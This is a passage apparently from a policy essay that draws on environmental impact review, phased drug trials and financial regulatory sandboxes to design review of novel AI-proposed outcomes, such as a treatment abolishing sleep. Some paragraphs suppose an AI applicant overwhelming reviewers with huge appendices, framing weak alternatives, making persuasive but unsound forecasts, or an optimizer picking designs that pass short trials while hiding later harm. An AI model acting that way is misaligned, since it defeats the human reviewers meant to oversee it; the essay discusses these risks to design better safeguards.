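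A law that requires only disclosure is easier for courts to enforce, because judges can check whether an agency studied the deer much more easily than they can decide whether skiing is worth more than deer. In a review of novel outcomes, the same limit would leave officials less room to impose their own tastes. But disclosure protects people only if somebody with the power to stop a bad project reads the forecast and uses that power. An assessment could give a reviewer of novel outcomes evidence, but it could not replace the requirement for approval.

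### Promises by other people, and worst cases

Most of the predicted harm in the Methow Valley would have come from private building around the resort, which only the state and the county could control. The Court allowed the Forest Service to go ahead before either had acted. The sleep treatment would pose the same problem, because a health service cannot limit working hours. If a reviewer allowed wide use assuming that lawmakers would later protect the working week, and they never did, employers could claim the extra eight hours. A stricter gate would require the protection to be in force before the treatment spread.

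The Forest Service also defended the vaguer parts of its statement by saying that it would review a detailed plan before construction began. This defence is reasonable if the later reviewer is really free to say no. However, each approval encourages the applicant to spend more money and other people to make plans, which makes the final approval harder to refuse. The designers of a scheme with several stages have to decide which questions an applicant must answer at each stage, or the hard questions may be repeatedly postponed.

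The Court's decision about worst cases is less suitable for novel outcomes. Federal rules once required agencies to describe the worst case when important information was missing or too expensive to obtain. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality replaced this with a requirement to summarize the credible scientific evidence, because it thought describing worst cases gave too much weight to highly speculative harms. Agencies still had to discuss remote but severe consequences, based on scientific opinion.

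That was sensible for a ski resort, since biologists know a lot about deer. But if nobody has lived in a sleepless society, there may be hardly any evidence to summarize, and readers could mistake a short summary for a sign of low risk. The critics of worst-case analysis were right that people can imagine a catastrophe following from almost anything. A reviewer could limit such speculation by asking for the worst outcome that existing evidence does not rule out, and the smallest trial that would rule it out.

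### Irreversible commitments

Every full statement must list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the project would involve. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023. The older wording, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, covered resources in general. On a plain reading, officials no longer have to list the permanent loss of something that belongs to a state or a private owner, but they must still describe any unavoidable harm to the environment.

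The duty is only to disclose, so a project with a long list can still go ahead. A separate list is still useful because a simple total of costs and benefits leaves out the value of keeping an option open. Suppose two versions of the sleep treatment have the same expected benefits and side effects. If patients can go back to sleeping after they stop taking one version but not the other, a reviewer should know that before comparing the totals.

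Even the older wording would be too narrow for novel outcomes. The word "resources" suggests land, timber and money, but some of the most permanent effects of the sleep treatment might be on contracts, habits and expectations. Employers could redesign jobs around people who never sleep, and builders could stop providing bedrooms. After a generation, most voters might not remember sleeping, which would make them poor judges of whether giving it up had been a mistake.

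### Whether assessment changes projects

The evidence that assessments improve projects is mixed. In *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (2013), the Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General examined what happened after the EPA commented on other agencies' statements. It found that those agencies were making changes to reduce or remove environmental risks. It also called for someone to verify that they did what they had agreed to do, since revising a statement is easier than changing the work on site.

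Ulibarri and colleagues were more doubtful about the effect of public comments. They studied 27 water and energy projects in California whose final statements appeared between 2012 and 2017. They used a program to sort the sentences in each draft and final statement by subject, such as water, habitat or climate change, and then compared the two versions. If officials had taken up the public's concerns, the final versions should have given those concerns a larger share of the text. The researchers found no substantive change in emphasis.

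Their method would miss some improvements. An agency might move a power line away from a nesting site without writing any more about birds, or drop a bad idea before the draft because it expected criticism. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes public comment will reveal what an agency has overlooked. Ulibarri and colleagues also cite research showing that agencies are more likely to give a substantive answer to an organized interest group than to an individual resident, and people who want to keep sleeping would probably not have an organization, at least at first.

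They also mention the one study they knew of that examined how impact statements affect regulators' decisions. It found that the document itself had little influence, but the working group formed to prepare it had some. An AI system could probably write an excellent impact statement in an afternoon, but if the benefit comes mainly from months of argument between engineers, biologists and officials, that statement might be accurate and still not affect the decision.

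### How accurate the forecasts are

A few researchers have gone back to completed projects to compare the forecasts with what happened. *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) reports the first such audit on a national scale. Many predictions in impact statements are too vague to test, so Buckley selected the ones that gave a number and could be checked against monitoring data. Their average accuracy was 44%. Predictions were less accurate where the damage turned out worse than predicted (33% on average) than where it was no worse (53%).

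A British audit was more encouraging. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* covers 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could check only 488 of them and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate, so they confirmed fewer than half of all the predictions.

In the United States, an audit of 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements during the 1980s found few that were plainly wrong and even fewer unanticipated effects. But only 30% of the forecasts were clearly close to the actual result, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague.

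These percentages are not directly comparable because the auditors used different standards, of which Buckley's was the strictest. All three audits suggest that officials often identify the right kinds of effect but predict their size much less reliably. Most of the developments were presumably of familiar kinds, so officials could look at an earlier project nearby. Forecasts about a society without sleep would have no such precedent and would probably be worse.

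Buckley's method does suggest an improvement. A prediction in an impact statement is a hypothesis, and monitoring can test it only if the author says what will change, by how much and by when. A gate could require every forecast to meet this standard. A hospital could not check "family life may be affected", but it could check "in the first year, nurses will eat at least as many evening meals with their families as before".

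### Delay, length and recent reforms

Critics of the American system complain mostly about delay. The Council on Environmental Quality reports that final statements issued in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the notice of intent, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41% of the 2024 statements took two years or less. A small number take far longer. Between 2010 and 2024, agencies issued 15 statements that had taken 13 to 14 years.

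Lawsuits can add to the wait. Among major transport and energy projects that completed a federal study between 2010 and 2018, 28% of those needing a full environmental impact statement faced a lawsuit before construction. Solar projects had the highest rate, at nearly two-thirds.

The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, replies that environmental review is rarely the main cause of project delays. The official figures do not show whether this is true, because they include periods when work on a statement had stopped, and the Council did not try to find out why some reviews took so long.

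The statements are also long. The Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Report on Length of Environmental Impact Statements* (2020) puts the average final statement between 2013 and 2018 at 661 pages, with appendices averaging another 1,042. Federal rules at the time recommended fewer than 150 pages for a normal project, but only 7% of statements were that short.

In 2023 Congress added page limits and deadlines to the Act itself. A full statement may now have at most 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and the agency has two years to finish it. For the shorter assessments, the limits are 75 pages and one year. An agency that needs more time can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, and if the agency misses the deadline, the applicant can ask a court to set a new one. The page limits don't cover citations or appendices, so an agency can meet them by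 moving material into an appendix.

The amended Act also requires agencies to let applicants prepare their own statements under supervision. The agency must evaluate each statement independently and take responsibility for it. In 2025 Congress added a faster route. Applicants who pay 125% of the expected cost are entitled to a full statement within one year, or a shorter assessment within 180 days.

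These reforms may suit a highway whose builder has already spent years planning it. They would be risky with an AI applicant, which could search through thousands of designs before the review period began, then submit a persuasive statement with 20,000 pages of appendices on the first day. Reviewers would have only until the deadline to assess it. A better rule would limit how much the applicant could submit and start the review period only when the reviewers had everything they needed.

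### What carries over to novel outcomes

The requirement to study alternatives is particularly useful when a proposal comes from an optimizer, which normally outputs only the option that scored highest. Reviewers who see several options can ask what would be lost by choosing that one. An applicant can still make its preferred option look good by comparing it with weak alternatives, and a capable AI system would probably be good at this. It would help if the reviewers wrote the statement of purpose themselves and asked a separate team to suggest some of the alternatives.

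The Act's screening rules are harder to apply to novel AI outcomes. When officials do not know whether an effect will be significant, they can begin with the shorter assessment. They must do new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. These rules work because most federal proposals are routine. Almost every outcome outside the familiar region has effects of unknown significance, so these outcomes should get a fuller review when their significance is unknown.

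The regulator could use categorical exclusions to relax that rule over time. Once a new kind of outcome had become familiar, the regulator could add it to a list of outcomes that need no further review. The decision would be public, and others could challenge it.

The Act also allows an agency to assess a group of related actions in one "programmatic" document. The agency can rely on that analysis for five years when it reviews the individual actions, unless important new facts emerge. After five years, it must re-examine the analysis before relying on it again. A regulator could use this approach against the applicant in the previous section who asked 16 times to shorten sleep by half an hour. It would assess the abolition of sleep once, as a program, and judge each request as part of that program.

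Forecasting remains the weakest part of environmental impact assessment. The applicant usually understands its proposal better than the reviewer does, but may not understand the wider effects any better. In *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making* (1999), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong quotes an early assurance from the Ford Motor Company to a Los Angeles county official that exhaust gases disperse quickly and pose no pollution problem. Ford's engineers presumably knew engines far better than the official did, but they were wrong about what exhaust would do to a city's air when a great many people drove.

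Public comment is meant to correct such mistakes by bringing in people who know the setting. In the Methow Valley, the state's game department knew about the deer and could dispute the Forest Service's figure. A highly capable AI system might know more than its reviewers about both the treatment and the setting, so the reviewers would struggle to tell a sound forecast from a persuasive one. Nobody could offer local knowledge of a sleepless society either, because no such society exists.

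### An assessment of the sleep treatment

The standard headings in *Part 1502--Environmental Impact Statement*, an older version of the federal rules, include purpose and need, alternatives, the affected environment and environmental consequences. An assessment of the sleep treatment could start with these and add several more.

| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose and need | To reduce the harm that tiredness causes. The reviewers write this part, so the applicant cannot define the purpose as ending sleep. |
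| Alternatives | Shorter night shifts; treatment only for people with severe sleep disorders; a version that lets people skip an occasional night; the full treatment. |
| No action | How tiredness, accidents and working hours would probably change over 20 years without the treatment. |
| People affected | Patients, their partners and children, their employers, and people who decline the treatment. |
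| Consequences at each scale | Separate forecasts for 200 nurses, a tenth of all adults, and a majority of adults. |
| Irreversible commitments | Changes to the body that would outlast the treatment; jobs and homes that no longer allow for sleep. |
| Measures that depend on others | Limits on working hours and protection for people who still sleep, with the body responsible for each and whether it has acted. |
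| Missing information | What nobody knows, the worst outcome that the evidence does not rule out, and the smallest trial that would rule it out. |
| Predictions to check | Numbers with dates, such as how many nurses will have taken on extra shifts after six months. |
| Preparers | Who wrote each part, which AI systems they used, and what other designs those systems considered. |

The hospital could check the predictions about its 200 nurses within a year or two. It could learn much less about the forecast for most adults, because the nurses would still live among people who sleep. Shops would close at night, the nurses' children would go to bed, and an employer who demanded a 70-hour week could lose staff to one who did not.

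## Testing a proposal in phases: what drug trials do and where they have failed

Drug regulators depend less on forecasts than environmental officials do, because they can try a medicine on a few people and see what happens. The method took decades to develop, and Congress made two of the largest changes after disasters.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company did not test the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had labeled it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. The following year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

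A weakness of the 1938 law was that a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. The American AI Security Act would likewise let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline.

Thalidomide led to the second change. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug caused severe defects in roughly 10,000 babies. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept refusing the application as incomplete. But the American applicant had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, with almost no oversight and often without proper records of who took them.

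The 1962 amendments dealt with both problems. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug, whereas before, the agency's silence had been enough. The company also had to prove that the drug worked, get the consent of the people it tested the drug on, and submit its plans for human trials to the FDA. The agency's new rules divided those trials into phases. According to Carpenter and Ezell, this approach owed much to researchers at the National Cancer Institute.

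### What each phase asks

A company tests a drug on animals before it asks to test it on people. The FDA then has 30 days to object, and it can stop a trial later with an order called a clinical hold. An independent ethics committee must also approve the trial and can withdraw its approval.

| Stage | Usual number of people | Main question | Share of candidates that moved on, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
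| Phase I | 20 to 80, usually healthy volunteers | What does the drug do in the body, and how much can people tolerate? | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to help, and what are its common side effects? | 29% |
| Phase III | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Does it help enough to justify its risks? | 58% |
| FDA review | No new participants | Does the whole file support approval? | 91% |

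The percentages come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, which compiled them with two data companies. Of 100 drugs that entered Phase I, about 52 reached Phase II, 15 reached Phase III and 8 won approval. All 100 had looked promising enough in the laboratory and in animals for somebody to pay for human trials. The 15 that reached Phase III had also done well in patients, but more than 40% of them failed in that phase.

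Some of these failures were commercial, since companies also abandon candidates that they no longer expect to make money. Even so, the figures are a reason for caution about approving a novel outcome on the strength of a good pilot. Most drug candidates that enter human trials fail, even though their developers have long experience, detailed knowledge of the body and a strong financial reason to drop weak candidates early.

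Phase III trials are persuasive mainly because they include a comparison. A patient who improves after taking a drug might have improved anyway. American rules therefore require researchers to separate the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". Researchers usually do this by assigning patients at random to the drug or to a control group, and by keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. A hospital could assign nurses to the sleep treatment at random, but the nurses would know whether they had slept.

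The regulator also takes part well before the final decision. Carpenter and Ezell note that it sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. The FDA wants companies to meet with it by the end of Phase II, before the most expensive trials begin, to discuss what evidence they will present. The agency can then object to a badly designed trial while the company can still change it.

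### The 3+3 rule

In Phase I, researchers must decide how quickly to raise the dose. Many cancer trials, which use patients instead of healthy volunteers, follow a procedure called "3+3". Three patients take a dose, and doctors watch them for a fixed period, often three or four weeks. If none has a serious reaction, the next three patients take a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and researchers raise it only if none of those three has a serious reaction. In any other case, they stop raising the dose.

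Suppose each patient has a probability p of a serious reaction during that period, and that one patient's reaction does not affect another's. The chance that none of the first three reacts is (1 − p)^3. The chance that exactly one reacts is 3p(1 − p)^2, and the next three are then all well with probability (1 − p)^3. The total chance of moving up is therefore

(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^5.

A dose has about a 91% chance of passing if it seriously harms 10% of patients, 49% if it harms 30%, and 17% if it harms half. Doctors accept such a crude rule partly because the patients are already very ill and a higher dose may be their best hope. The rule would be much harder to defend in a trial on healthy nurses.

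Small groups are even less likely to reveal rare harms. When p is 0.01, testing moves up 99.9% of the time. This is one reason for the later, larger phases. If the sleep treatment killed one person in 1,000, there would be an 82% chance that nobody in a trial of 200 nurses would die from it. With 3,000 people, the chance would fall to 5%.

Enrolling more patients does not help if the harm appears only after the trial ends, because the p in the formula is the chance of a reaction during the trial. For a drug that destroys the liver in the fourth month, p is zero in a four-week trial, and every dose will pass under the rule.

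### Fialuridine, 1993

Something similar happened with fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. Animal tests had not revealed the danger, and patients in earlier trials had taken the drug for only two or four weeks. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health began giving it to 15 patients, who were to take it for about six months.

In the thirteenth week one patient went into liver failure, and the researchers stopped the trial at once. But the drug had already damaged the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and some patients kept getting worse after they stopped taking it. Seven patients developed severe liver damage. Five died, and two needed liver transplants to survive.

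Some warning signs had appeared in the earlier trials, but hepatitis B also damages the liver, so doctors could reasonably blame the disease. An FDA task force later advised researchers to begin by assuming that the drug had caused any death or serious illness, even when the patient's disease could easily explain it. The agency then proposed stricter reporting rules.

The same confusion could arise with night-shift nurses, who already have higher rates of exhaustion and strained marriages than most people. If a nurse on the sleep treatment became depressed, her doctor might well blame the job. A control group of similar nurses would help if the trial lasted long enough for a difference between the groups to appear.

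### TGN1412, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody intended to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases by acting on the immune system. In March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy young men received it and two received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount monkeys had tolerated.

Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart. Each of the six men who received the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of his dose, and within a day all were critically ill with failing organs. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers. The drug acts on human immune cells in a way it does not act on the corresponding monkey cells, so the huge safety margin had provided very little protection.

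If the staff had treated one man and waited two hours, the other five would probably have been spared. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency, which advises on drug approval in the European Union, issued guidance on first trials in people. For high-risk drugs, it advised companies to base the starting dose on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in humans, not only on what animals could survive, and to leave time between dosing the first few participants.

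### BIA 10-2474, 2016

By 2016 leaving time between participants was normal practice, but it was not enough to protect volunteers in the trial of BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug that the Portuguese company Bial was testing in Rennes, France. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others had taken up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without serious harm. In the next group, six people received 50 milligrams a day and two received a placebo.

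On the evening of the fifth day, one of the six went to hospital. The next morning, before anyone had established what was wrong with him, staff gave the other five another dose. The man died a week later, and four of the five developed neurological symptoms.

The doses had been safe when taken once, and lower doses had been safe when taken repeatedly, but neither result showed what 50 milligrams would do when taken every day. The trial's staff also had the power to stop the trial but did not use it in time. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance to cover repeated doses more fully. Companies now have to write down in advance which events will halt a trial and the highest exposure they will allow.

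Six people died in the three trials, and several more suffered lasting injuries. That is a terrible record for studies that were supposed to be careful, but Massengill's untested liquid killed over 100 people within weeks, and thalidomide harmed thousands before anyone understood the cause. Testing in phases limited the damage because people outside the trials had not taken the drugs.

### Fewer trials before approval

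European regulators added precautions to the earliest trials, while the FDA has been requiring fewer repeat trials in the final phase. It long interpreted American law to mean that a drug needed two good trials before approval. In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed it to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug works or on related drugs.

By then, approval based on a single trial was an exception, but it has since become common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. From 2017 onward, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. He warns that relying on a single study may bring new treatments to patients sooner but weakens the evidence that they are safe and effective.

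Early in 2026 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its center for vaccines and gene therapies, announced in a medical journal that one trial would become the default. Eyes On Eyecare's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026) quotes their complaint that manufacturers had been confused for decades about when the agency would accept a single trial. Their announcement also caused confusion. Both men left the agency that spring, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA's return to reliability*. The acting commissioner later wrote that an earlier article by the two men had not communicated FDA policy, which could be found in the agency's guidance database.

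In June the agency published a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether it makes one trial plus supporting evidence the new default. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) finds that it does not, while Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) finds that it does.

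Under the draft, a company with only one trial generally needs either strong supporting evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial. Strong support would usually come from good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of approved drugs that work the same way. A highly persuasive trial would include a broad range of patients at several sites, measure an outcome as serious as death or irreversible illness, and lose track of very few participants. Its results would be consistent across different groups of patients.

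Related trials could not provide strong support for the sleep treatment, because no approved drug abolishes sleep and doctors have not tried one for any similar condition. Reviewers would have to depend on the trial itself. The FDA also warns that the usual statistical test may produce too many false successes when scientists had little reason to expect a drug to work. Most proposals from outside the familiar region fit that description.

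The draft also contains a good argument for a second trial. If researchers repeat a trial exactly, the same hidden flaw can mislead them twice. Two different trials are less likely to share a flaw. A regulator could therefore test the sleep treatment on night nurses in a city and on parents of young children in a farming district. If only the nurses benefited, the regulator would know the result depended on something about their lives.

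The FDA will accept more uncertainty when a disease is deadly and has no good treatment, because many patients with such a disease would rather take a chance than wait. Ordinary tiredness is common and seldom fatal, and most people already have a remedy for it. By the FDA's reasoning, the sleep treatment is among the products that need the strongest evidence.

The FDA also wants the earliest trials to start sooner. The June reforms include a pilot program to shorten the preparations for first trials in people, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026). AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) lists separate draft guidance on choosing the first dose. Faster paperwork need not make a trial more dangerous, since the timing that mattered in London and Rennes was the interval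 between doses.

### The plausible mechanism route

Some treatments cannot go through ordinary phases because there are too few patients. In 2025 doctors treated a baby known as KJ for CPS1 deficiency, a very rare genetic disease that leaves the body unable to clear ammonia. The gene-editing therapy they used was made for him alone, so it could not be tested in a randomized trial.

Makary and Prasad used his case that November to argue for a "plausible mechanism pathway." In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (FDA, 2026), which focuses on gene editing and related RNA-based therapies. The developer has to identify a specific abnormality, clearly link it to the disease, and aim the therapy directly at the cause or something close to it (AABB, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene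 Therapies*, 2026).

The developer then has to show that the therapy reached its target and that the patient improved. Instead of a control group, reviewers can use the disease's natural history, the course it normally takes without treatment. If every untreated child with a condition loses the ability to walk by age five, one treated child who is running at eight is impressive evidence. According to the FDA's general guidance, trials without their own control group are most convincing when the normal course of the disease is well known and the improvement is too large for bias to explain.

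The legal standard has not changed, and developers must still provide substantial evidence of effectiveness, as AGG's *New Frontier* (2026) emphasizes. An FDA official quoted in BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions* calls the arrangement a framework for reaching approval, not a new pathway. Patient groups complain that the framework may be too narrow. According to comments reported in Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's plausible mechanism framework may exclude patients it aims to help*, many rare diseases have no well-documented natural history, so the patients who most need an exception may not qualify.

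This is the closest that drug law comes to approving something with almost no comparable precedent. Only the treatment lacked precedent, though, since everyone already knew that it would be good for KJ to be healthy. Like the laser in Armstrong's cancer example, the therapy was a new way to reach a familiar kind of outcome, so reviewers only had to find out whether it worked and what else it did.

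The sleep treatment presents the opposite problem. Its natural history is very well documented, since everyone knows what happens to people who sleep. Biologists might also learn exactly how the treatment keeps a person alert. But there is no similar account of how an extra eight waking hours would lead to a better life. A plausible mechanism would have to include how employers, families and competitors respond to the tablet, and how those responses affect the things people value. An expert in gene editing could not confirm most of those steps.

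In the autumn of 2026 the FDA took the idea further in new draft guidance. Patients with the same genetic disease may have different errors in the same gene, so each needs a slightly different therapy. Peter Marks, who used to run the agency's center for such products, joked in 2024, "I don't think we can have three billion visits to the FDA a year", referring to the roughly three billion letters in the human genome. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* explains that under the draft guidance a developer defines an "individualized feature space", a set of limits within which its therapies may vary. According to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*, the developer can add a new version to an existing license without another clinical trial if the version falls within those limits and passes laboratory checks for safety and activity.

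A regulator of AI outcomes would find this attractive, because an AI system could propose variations faster than any office could read them. It is reasonable for gene therapies that Marks expected to be 99.9% identical, but it would be much riskier with a strong optimizer and many adjustable features. Suppose a license for the sleep treatment set an upper and a lower limit on each of ten features, such as dose, timing and the age of the patient. Setting every feature at one of its limits would give 1,024 possible combinations. A trial might have covered three or four of them, and an optimizer could just as easily choose one of the others. The Rennes trial went wrong with only two features, the size of the dose and the number of days.

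### Whether a social outcome can meet the same conditions

Regulators learn a great deal from drug trials because researchers can recruit many similar subjects, most of the harm appears before the trial ends, and that harm is confined to the participants. Most of the drug disasters happened when one of these conditions failed or when researchers moved too fast to benefit from them. All three conditions are harder to meet with novel social outcomes.

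A trial of 3,000 patients is informative because it amounts to nearly 3,000 separate tests. People who share a workplace provide less information per person because the same conditions can affect all their results. If one hospital has a kind manager, for example, all of its nurses may do well on the sleep treatment. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r measures, from 0 to 1, how similar results are within a group. With 200 nurses in each of 20 hospitals and an r of 0.05, the divisor is 10.95, so the 4,000 nurses provide about as much information as 365 unrelated people.

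That would still be a respectable trial for questions about nurses. A question about hospitals, such as whether managers would lengthen shifts, would have 20 subjects, and a question about national labor law would have one. Adding more nurses would not change either number.

Whether the second condition is met, that harm appears in time, depends on the outcome. Heart trouble or confusion might show up within a year of giving up sleep. It would take much longer to learn how children turn out when their parents are awake all night, or whether people who never rest lose interest in their work at 50. Researchers could keep the first volunteers many years ahead of everyone else, much as the European guidance now keeps the first participant in a risky trial ahead of the second. But during a 20-year lead, people would still die because tired drivers fell asleep, and voters would be under pressure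 to shorten the lead.

A trial's time limit is more dangerous when a capable optimizer designs the treatments. Suppose an AI designs thousands of treatments and keeps those that seem likely to pass a one-year trial. It will discard the ones that cause harm in the first year and keep many that cause harm in the second. Selecting for treatments that pass has this effect even if the AI doesn't intend it. Fialuridine got through its short trials by bad luck, but a search like this could routinely produce treatments whose harm appears only after the trial ends.

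The third condition may be the hardest to meet. One volunteer's liver failure does not damage another volunteer's liver. Some medical products can spread infection, but specialists know many of the warning signs, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, while no such list exists for the spread of a new way of living.

Trial results can also be misleading when a treatment affects people who didn't take it. Suppose 200 nurses share 1,000 hours of paid overtime a week, or five hours each. Half of them take the sleep treatment, volunteer for more shifts and end up with eight hours each, leaving two for each of the others. The hospital still offers the same amount of overtime, but a researcher who compared the groups would credit the treatment with six extra hours of paid work a week. Half of that apparent benefit is a loss to the control group. If all 200 nurses took the treatment, they would be back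 to five hours each.

The researcher could avoid this error by comparing whole hospitals, some with the treatment and some without. But hospitals compete for staff and patients, so the effects might spread between them too. Larger units contain the effects better, but there are fewer of them to compare.

Consent becomes difficult for the same reason. Since 1962 American law has generally required researchers to get consent from the people they experiment on, and the nurses who took the treatment could give it. But the colleagues who lost overtime would also be part of the experiment, without having taken the treatment or agreed to take part. Researchers would learn more from a trial across a whole town than from one in a single hospital, because shops, schools and employers could begin to adapt, but they would also be experimenting on every resident who had declined the treatment.

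## Confining the first trials to a small setting: regulatory sandboxes

A trial in one town is safer than a national one only if its effects stay in the town. Financial regulators have worked on a smaller version of this problem since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox. Sandboxes are supervised trials that are meant to confine any harm from a product to a small group of customers.

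### How the British sandbox works

British firms normally need the FCA's authorization before they can sell financial products. This made it hard for start-ups to try a rough version on ten customers and then change it. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a dissertation chapter based partly on interviews with 21 financial technology firms, explains that authorization cost too much for such a small test. Firms also had to state exactly how a product would work before they knew.

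The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) set out the conditions for entry. The product had to be meant for the financial industry, differ significantly from existing products, and offer customers an identifiable benefit. The firm also had to show that it needed a live test and had studied the relevant rules and risks. A new firm that met these conditions could get a restricted authorization that covered only the test. If a firm already had full authorization, the FCA could explain how its rules applied, waive some of them, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test. Such a promise did not protect the firm from claims by its customers, and the FCA intended to keep the right to close the trial.

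The FCA accepted firms in groups, with two six-month test periods a year. A case officer helped each firm design its test, and the firm's authorization capped how much business it could do. Every firm also needed an exit plan so that it could stop at any point with minimal harm to customers. After the test, the firm wrote a final report on the results. If it wanted to continue, it could then apply to have the restrictions lifted.

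Customers also needed protection. *Built on sand?* (2015), a commentary by the law firm RPC, lists four options that the FCA considered. Customers could give informed consent, as patients do in drug trials. The FCA could set disclosure and compensation terms separately for each test. Customers could keep their usual rights to complain and claim compensation. Or the firm running the test could promise to cover any losses and prove in advance that it had the money. A post on the legal news site JD Supra mentions that if a test did not go as expected, the firm might also have to put customers back in the position they would have been in without the test.

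In one test, a firm sent pounds to South Africa by converting them into a digital currency and then into rand, and every transfer took less than an hour. In many tests of this kind, the FCA made firms guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's value interest-free. The FCA made that firm hold extra capital in case it had to make many such loans at once.

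A third firm was testing automated financial advice. Its customers received a report as soon as they answered an online questionnaire, but the firm told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it. The firm could therefore test the whole automated process while the adviser could still catch mistakes before customers acted on the report.

Refunds and extra capital work well when the possible loss is money. They would be much less useful in a trial of the sleep treatment, because no sponsor could restore a nurse's marriage if it ended during the test. An adviser's check also depends on the adviser knowing what good advice looks like, and no profession has that kind of knowledge about living without sleep.

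### What happened to the first firms

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two groups of firms. The FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50. Of the firms accepted, 41 had tested a product or were still testing one. The other nine could not begin, some because they had not found a partner such as a bank.

Three-quarters of the firms in the first group completed their tests, and about 90% of those were continuing toward a wider launch. About a third of the firms that tested had made substantial changes to their business model because of what they learned. The success rate is much higher than for new drugs, about 8% of which get from the first human trials to approval. The FCA may have chosen good firms and advised them well, but easy tests could produce the same figures. The only firm the report mentions using its exit plan did so because too few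 customers signed up.

Entry has since become harder. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the sandbox accepted 13% of applicants in 2025, compared with about 34% in the first two groups. The agency often rejects products that other firms already sell widely and directs their makers to the ordinary authorization process. A regulator of novel outcomes could likewise turn away anything that had become familiar, because a trial system can handle only a few proposals at a time.

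### Whether sandboxes help the firms that enter them

Most of the statistical research on sandboxes is about whether they help firms raise money. This is hard to measure because the FCA does not choose firms at random, so firms that do well in the sandbox may have been better to begin with.

To deal with this problem, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later, since the FCA had judged both groups good enough. They also compared sandbox firms with firms that never entered, matching them on characteristics such as age, industry and location. In both comparisons, entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal.

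They also found that entry increased a firm's chance of raising any capital by about 50%, though from a low base. In an average quarter, the chance rose from 6.1% to 9.2%. If quarters are independent, the chance of raising money at least once in a year goes from about 22% to about 32%. The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

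Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about the participants. They paired each sandbox firm with a similar young firm outside the sandbox. Sandbox firms had more employees than the firms they were paired with, and were about 5 percentage points more likely to raise money in any given quarter. But the researchers found no significant improvement after firms entered the sandbox. Sandbox firms raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards.

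They did find a benefit for the wider industry. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its line of business two or three quarters later, and more of the existing ones raised money after a year. One possible reason is imitation. Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, for example, agreed with the FCA that investors could show they understood the risks by taking short online quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

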